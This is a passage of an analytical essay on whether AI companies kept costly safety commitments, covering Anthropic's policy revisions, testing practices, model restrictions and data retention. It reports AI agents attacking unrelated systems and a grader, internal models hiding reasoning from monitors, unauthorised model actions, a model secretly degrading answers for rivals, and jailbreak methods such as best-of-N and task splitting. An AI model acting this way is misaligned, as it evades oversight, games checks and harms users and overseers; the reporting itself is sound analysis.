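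On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum about military use. No public evidence connects the two events. Within a week, the company gave up what was probably its most expensive promise but refused, at some risk, to give up two narrow bans, a combination that is hard to explain with any simple theory of which commitments survive.

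### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops while others go on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Anthropic gave up the promise while conceding that this situation had not yet arisen.

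In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited three practical problems. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. RAND, a research institute, had described the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the best-equipped state hackers, as "currently not possible".

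According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also justified the change by saying that the old policy put Anthropic under pressure not to find its models dangerous, since such a finding could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Suppose that a company would have to pause for three months, at a cost of $5 billion, if its new model had crossed the threshold, and that the experts testing the model are evenly split on whether it has. Without anyone lying, managers can reasonably ask for another study, and by the time it is finished a newer model may have replaced the one in question. Something like this has already happened with biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial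 to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. The company said it had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution in such cases. It could do so because the safeguards cost far less than a pause.

The threshold for AI that can do AI research is a more troubling case. In February 2026, a model would reach the lower level of this threshold if it could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted on its page of policy updates that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, which requires a model to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

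Under the old rule, a company whose model crossed the lower threshold had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic had already volunteered to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, so outsiders would still get some information. But a company moved a threshold that it was close to reaching and that would have been burdensome to cross, as we would expect from Karnofsky's argument about pressure.

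Anthropic has since revised the threshold again. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company will consider it crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress is running at double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

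Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years in one would mean an 81-fold gain. The second case also ignores AI's contribution when it only keeps progress at its usual speed. If progress would have fallen to a third of that speed without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, AI would have tripled the speed of research, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic says it wants to catch runaway acceleration, which is reasonable, but the choice also makes an expensive finding less likely.

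### Was it better to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular Risk Reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are, even when it goes ahead anyway.

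That last change may be the best argument for the new policy, because a company has less reason to avoid finding danger once the finding no longer forces a pause. But the finding also has less effect. Williams and Freund observed that pausing would have sent a credible signal that the danger was serious, while a report that admits high risk and defends the launch won't get the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

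GovAI's researchers also objected that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's might now weaken theirs without offering anything in return. And they said Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a board vote before it deployed models above a certain level. Neither would cost much, so competition alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic left them out.

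### OpenAI's rival clause and its computing pledge

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still protect people better than the other developer does.

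These conditions have some value, especially the public announcement, which would let customers and regulators object. But the change still weakened OpenAI's commitment. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other three conditions, and the clause applies just when safeguards begin to reduce sales because customers can get the same abilities elsewhere with fewer refusals.

OpenAI's computing pledge failed more plainly. In July 2023 the company promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team would work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to its share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.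 Leike wrote publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power.

The pledge covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be about 2% of the total after two years and about a quarter of 1% after four. OpenAI still dropped the pledge. The revenue explanation fits this well, because in the early years every chip given to the team was one that couldn't serve customers or train the next product, and no customer could check who was using the chips.

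### The tests customers pay for

Tests have lasted better than promises to stop if a test fails. Some tests serve customers. For example, a bank that uses an AI agent to read its email wants to know how often the agent makes things up and whether a stranger could take control of it by hiding instructions in a message. Tests for catastrophic abilities mostly protect people other than the customer.

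Some safety testing also serves the business. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, that would match or beat the hundreds of outsiders who search for them for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with the outsiders' results on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Although Anthropic judged its own success, this kind of testing should survive because automated attacks are cheap to repeat and the skills needed to protect a weapons filter probably overlap with those needed to protect a bank's email agent.

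Companies have been under more pressure to cut back tests for rare catastrophic abilities, usually to meet launch dates. If a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week, cutting the tests from eight weeks to one is worth $350 million. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in 2024 to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR wrote that it had tested o3, which OpenAI released that month, in a relatively short time.

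OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That could be true, in which case it redesigned its tests without weakening them. But one person who worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Faster tests are as good as slower ones only if they can find problems like those, and OpenAI hasn't shown outsiders that its tests can.

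Anthropic was more open about its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk from these lapses was minimal.

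Anthropic responded by loosening the rules. The new policy doubled the interval to six months. It also removed a safety margin, which had required tests to show that a model with six times the effective computing power would still be below the threshold. Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had led its teams to test often instead of testing well, and that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that simply found testing a nuisance would give the same ones, so a reader can't tell from the policy whether they were the real reasons.

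### Who checks the results?

One remedy is outside review. Anthropic's policy requires it for a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an expert couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review.

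The policy sensibly bars Anthropic from choosing a reviewer whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies. Bond issuers had no such rule when they began paying for ratings. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. It still needs the companies' permission to see anything, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

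In October 2026, METR used its access to publish a critical review. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued, through a long chain of claims, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Among other things, it claimed that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden faults in their goals were very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably limit the harm if some models misbehaved.

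METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious criticism because Anthropic's models improve every few months, and limited ability is the one protection that is certain to weaken as they do.

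The review is also good evidence that outside access can be useful. Anthropic gave access to an evaluator that then said embarrassing things about the company shortly before its shares went on sale, and a rating agency paid by Anthropic might have been less critical.

OpenAI had a dispute the same month about contact with the same evaluator. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said its investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR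 was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Companies are entitled to protect their secrets, and an employee can break a fair rule while raising a fair concern. Either way, evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and some employees will now be more careful about doing so. Anthropic's policy has stronger protection on paper, including anonymous reporting and a ban on contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, but it hasn't yet faced a comparable public dispute over an evaluator.

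### The decisions that cost time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies had to slow down. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build better AI (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them.

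Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how it trains models as well as the finished product. It had begun doing so by November. Everything else in the plan needed cooperation between companies or governments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took the same position in the prospectus it filed in October, and he concluded that the company would not slow down alone. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI.

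*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the prospectus also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that it could lose the race, so it can say it disclosed the risk in either case.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was taking two measures on its own, which went further than its prospectus had suggested. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also would not use that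 model for research to make future models more capable.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

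Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth depended on new models, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.7 billion on a $17 billion quarter. The true cost must be much smaller, because existing models keep selling, the computers can serve customers in the meantime, and research on the next model continues. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause was simply a natural break between training runs. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a natural break.

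Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. One morning's trading in a volatile new share is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw a serious financial sacrifice.

Forecasters think the benefit to everyone else is small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could automate its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives, so the two sets of figures aren't independent.

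| Measure | What it would postpone | Median or central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait, required by law | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
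| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect, but even a week would be only a sixth of the time Anthropic gave up. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. Research continues during this wait too, because the company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

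Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, so both could be right. Six weeks may matter a good deal to Anthropic's market position but hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. The company's own loss, which was probably real but modest, is the relevant figure for judging its intentions, but the table is more relevant for judging safety. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he changed the 50 to 85 after reading the details.

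### Are promises that depend on rivals stronger or emptier?

In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

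Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. By Amodei's own description of the race, companies are normally close together. At least one is also likely to be careless. If five companies were close together and each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that at least one would fail to do so would be about two thirds.

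Anthropic warns that it will often not know which situation it is in. As Williams and Freund pointed out, the old policy began with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if rivals were careless, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic raises if rivals are careful. The new policy therefore favours carrying on when nobody knows what rivals are doing, where the old one favoured caution.

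A defender could reply that a promise to stop might be believable if companies agreed to stop together, even though a promise to stop alone never was. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A company that promises to stop only if the others do need not fear being the only one to stop. To see whether that is enough, suppose two companies are deciding whether to pause for three months. Pausing costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales. Each values the reduction in risk at $2 billion if both pause and $1 billion if only one does. If just one pauses, the other takes $5 billion of its business.

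| | The rival pauses | The rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **The company pauses** | Gains $1 billion | Loses $5 billion |
| **The company goes ahead** | Gains $6 billion | Breaks even |

Both companies would rather pause together than race, but if one pauses, the other does even better by going ahead and taking its customers. A conditional promise protects a company from losing $5 billion, but the company could still gain $6 billion by breaking it. The promise holds only if breaking it costs more than $5 billion, through a fine, lost customers or the end of future cooperation. The threat of losing future cooperation usually helps when companies face the same choice repeatedly. It helps less if one of them believes that winning this round will put it ahead for good, as some people in AI do.

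A law could supply the missing penalty. With any fine above $5 billion, each company in the example would pause regardless of what the other did. Amodei asked for roughly this in November. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside every frontier company, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. The government could also block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed Amodei's insistence that the new rules should not shield companies from lawsuits or stop states from going further.

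Critics wanted more, and Lifland argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because America's lead is too short for a domestic slowdown to make the risk very small.

Supporting such a law hurts Anthropic less than stopping alone would, and Amodei had said openly in September that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His proposal is therefore weak evidence of self-sacrifice, but that doesn't make it a bad one, since a rule that suits the companies is more likely to last.

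For now, though, Anthropic's conditional promises are weaker than the promise they replaced. They apply in the easy cases, when Anthropic is far ahead or everyone is already behaving well, but not in the close race that made a promise necessary. They could become stronger than the old promise if evaluators inside each company could confirm who had stopped and a government punished those who hadn't. Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but there are no such penalties.

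Amodei did make one promise that didn't refer to rivals. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". In 2023 the company had tied its promise to tests that outsiders could at least argue about. The new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and changing their minds now would mean losing most of their business.

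## When does holding back a model make money?

A company that carries on training can still limit who uses the finished model. It might give the model to a few organisations, sell access to it only on its own computers, or keep it for its own staff. This usually costs less than pausing training, and sometimes it earns more than selling to everyone.

Suppose a company has enough chips to produce 100 billion tokens a day. A few large customers would buy all of those tokens at $100 per million, while the wider market would pay $40 per million. If the company has to set a single price, it earns $10 million a day by selling only to the large customers and $4 million by opening the model to everyone. Now suppose it gets ten times as many chips, but the large customers don't need any more tokens. Restricting the model would still earn $10 million a day, while general release would earn $40 million.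 A company that considered only revenue would therefore restrict a new model while chips were scarce and release it once it had more.

Restricted access has other commercial advantages. A company that knows its customers can bill them under contract and spot misuse more easily. Rivals get fewer chances to train their own models on its model's answers. If the weights stay on the company's own computers, nobody else can run the model without paying.

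A company that holds back a model can lose customers to a rival with a similar one, and those customers may not come back. A model that only the company's staff can use brings in no sales.

### From GPT-2 to the first Claude

OpenAI had no customers when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. It released the model in four sizes, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion, and watched for misuse. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the public case for waiting, while Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. Both later co-founded Anthropic. Waiting gave OpenAI little control, because in August two recent graduates released their own copy of the full-size model, which took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

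By June 2020 OpenAI was offering GPT-3 as a commercial product. Customers sent their prompts to OpenAI's computers and never received the weights. OpenAI said that sales would pay for its research, that few developers could run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily than if it released the weights. It also kept a waiting list and reviewed customers' applications before they launched. The waiting list limited sales, and OpenAI dropped it after 17 months, crediting better safeguards. But it has kept the weights of its flagship models private ever since, which protects its sales.

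Anthropic gave up more by holding back Claude. It had a working version by the summer of 2022 but delayed the release, partly to do more testing and partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Claude didn't go on sale until March 2023. Nobody knows whether an earlier Claude would have done as well, but the race started anyway and OpenAI took the consumer market.

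Some people who talked to Amodei in those years came away believing that Anthropic would never sell a model better than its rivals' best. The company made no such promise in public. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which it said beat competing models on most of the common tests.

### Why Meta opened its models and then closed them

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online, and Meta couldn't recall them. That July, Meta made Llama 2 free for most commercial uses. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users still needed Meta's permission, which protected Meta from its biggest rivals but did nothing for public safety.

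Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta released Llama openly because he didn't want the company to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps depended on Apple's phones, and because he expected outside developers to make Llama better and cheaper to run. Open release suited Meta because it is an advertising company, which gains from cheap AI whether or not anyone pays for it.

Then AI became much more expensive. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend at least $115 billion that year. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to publish the weights of later versions.

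Advertisers still supplied nearly all of Meta's revenue, but the company now had a larger investment to earn back and a greater risk of handing the results to competitors. Zuckerberg's safety argument may be sincere, because a stronger model is more dangerous in the wrong hands. But the decision to close the weights is poor evidence of his sincerity, since Meta now also had a commercial reason to close them.

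### Who got Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Attackers could use the same ability against hospitals or power grids. Willison (2026), an independent developer, summarised Anthropic's argument for holding the model back, which was that the software industry needed time to prepare.

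Anthropic controlled access to the model through Project Glasswing. The programme had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By June the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was inviting about 150 more organisations.

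Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. This was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. It was also two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.1, a generally available model of the same class, based on prices in mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

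Charging a few customers a high price looks like the first half of the chip example. A draft announcement that leaked in March reportedly described the model as expensive to run, so Anthropic may have had trouble serving everyone even if it had wanted to. But Glasswing was too small to be a good business on its own. If 200 organisations had each spent $1 million a month, the monthly total would have been $200 million, about 5% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue that quarter.

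The programme probably earned more indirectly. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the restrictions became a selling point to businesses that wanted AI they could trust. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, but its revenue was growing so fast that nobody can say how much of the rise came from its reputation for caution.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to impress investors. Outsiders could check part of the evidence, because Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. It said the model had found nearly all of them, and worked out many ways to exploit them, without human help. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known, so at first readers had to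 take much of the total on trust.

According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group also reportedly got around the restriction, reaching Mythos on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. A few customers are easier to monitor than the general public, but each has staff and contractors whose access could be misused.

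### A rival sells something similar

OpenAI restricted hacking help in a way that lost it fewer sales. In February 2026 it set up Trusted Access for Cyber, under which security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI gave approved members GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer requests for defensive security work, and said it would expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Everyone else could still buy the standard model with tighter safeguards.

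Later in April, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on hacking tests. GPT-5.5's filters still gave some protection, but Anthropic was now turning away customers who could buy a comparable model elsewhere.

In October, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of caring mainly about winning the race. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February and kept it from the public for about four months, probably giving up a good part of its lead. Ordinary testing would have taken some of that time anyway, so Anthropic deliberately gave up less than four months of sales. It still gave up some, because it kept waiting after its main rival had stopped. Mowshowitz, who has often criticised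 the company, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

On 9 June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to everyone and offered Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable for risky help with biology or hacking, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. By October Anthropic had three tiers of access for security professionals, a system much closer to OpenAI's than to the original Glasswing.

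Anthropic had said only that it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview itself, and it had said from the start that it wanted to sell models of that class once it had better safeguards. On paper, it redesigned the restriction. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that the release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and in May the company had also agreed to rent a large data centre from xAI. Better filters, more chips and an approaching share sale all favoured a June release, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

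One safeguard in Fable protected Anthropic more obviously than it protected the public. The system card disclosed in its fine print that the model would secretly give worse answers if it detected signs that someone was using it to develop a rival's frontier system. Anthropic could defend this as a way to slow less careful companies. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction.

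### What Anthropic decided and what the government decided

Three days after Fable went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
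| 7 April | Mythos Preview went only to Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5 went on general sale, and Mythos 5 went to vetted partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lost the right to use either model | US government |
| 12 June | Both models went offline worldwide | Anthropic, to comply with the order |
| After about 20 days | The models returned to the market | US government, by lifting its controls |
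| By 30 November | General release of new frontier models stopped until filters improve | Anthropic |

Parekh (2026) gives the length of the shutdown in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* and adds that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. Notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that Mythos 5 came back in stages, starting with a set of US organisations the government had approved.

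The government acted after Amazon's chief executive took a report of a jailbreak to the White House. Public accounts suggest the jailbreak involved little more than asking the model to fix a piece of code. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws, reviewed a technical account and thought the model was working as intended. The White House called the problem very serious but kept its evidence classified. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* made the best argument for intervening. Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so if anyone could easily get round them, the public in effect had the dangerous version.

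Anthropic had just put the model on sale, so the shutdown is not evidence of restraint on its part. But it showed every AI company that weak filters could take a whole product off the market. Anthropic was taking in about $130 million a day that quarter. If the two models would have supplied a tenth of that, 20 days offline cost it roughly $260 million, or less if customers switched to its older models. A company that expected another shutdown would have a good commercial reason to fix its filters before the next launch.

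### Models kept for internal use

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was delaying its next training run by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei gave no end date for the release pause. In a passage quoted by Johnson, Amodei said the company's filters for catching misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had already delayed some launches.

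So far Anthropic seems able to afford the pause. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that customers could keep using all its existing models and that OpenAI and Google had kept up frequent updates. The longer they do so while Anthropic waits, the more it stands to lose, so a pause that lasts well into 2027 would be much better evidence of restraint than one that ends in January.

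Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they sell. Many employees no longer believe their company can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

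A model without customers can still be valuable. It can write code, run experiments and help build its successor. It can also produce research results that advertise the company.

But a company can use a model for research while also selling it, so faster research alone isn't a reason to hold it back. The gain has to come from something the company would lose by releasing the model. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, and the company uses it only internally for four months. It loses $2 billion in sales, but chips that would have served customers can do research worth $600 million. Rivals also can't use the model to speed up their own research or train on its answers, which saves the company another $800 million. Holding back then costs a net $600 million, less than a third of the lost sales. If keeping the model from rivals were worth $1.6 billion instead, the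 company would come out $200 million ahead.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones probably vary a lot from month to month. But holding back a model gets cheaper as AI does more of the research, because chips become more valuable for research and each month of secrecy gives the company a larger advantage over competitors. A company could therefore keep a promise not to release a dangerous model mainly for commercial reasons.

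Holding back a model would also protect people from only some of the harm. It stops a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital, but it doesn't stop the model from acting against its developers' wishes, and the model may have more access to code and computers inside the company than any customer would give it. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

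Anthropic accepts this point. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson told Mills. Amodei said the company had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. In September it had already disclosed pausing the training of unreleased models for several weeks after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

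Limits on internal use are a better test of a company's intentions than limits on release, because holding back a release costs a company less when it can still use the model itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research is a limit on internal use, though it is short and Anthropic calls it an experiment.

Some insiders would like AI companies to keep their strongest models internal for good and sell products for business, science and mathematics that draw on those models. For example, a drug company might pay for a promising molecule without ever prompting the model. If that became a large business, AI companies could promise never to release their best models and lose very little money, while still running those models at full capacity themselves.

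## What happened when a monitoring rule cost enterprise sales?

When Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told business customers that it would keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the data so it could detect misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out the next day that the new rule overrode the zero data retention agreements some customers had negotiated. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic exempted eligible customers, and in November it began letting them store the data themselves.

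Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out the June terms, which covered Fable 5, the restricted Mythos 5 and any later model with similar abilities, wherever customers bought access. Customers could keep zero data retention for older Claude models, but had to turn retention on to use the new ones. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats for safety purposes.

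Anthropic's staff could open a business customer's conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used tools that blocked copying, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they opened a conversation. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

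### Why detection needs stored data

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version had a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The pattern is obvious when the requests are compared, but a system that discards each request after answering it can't compare them.

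Other attackers break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Many honest security staff ask the same questions.

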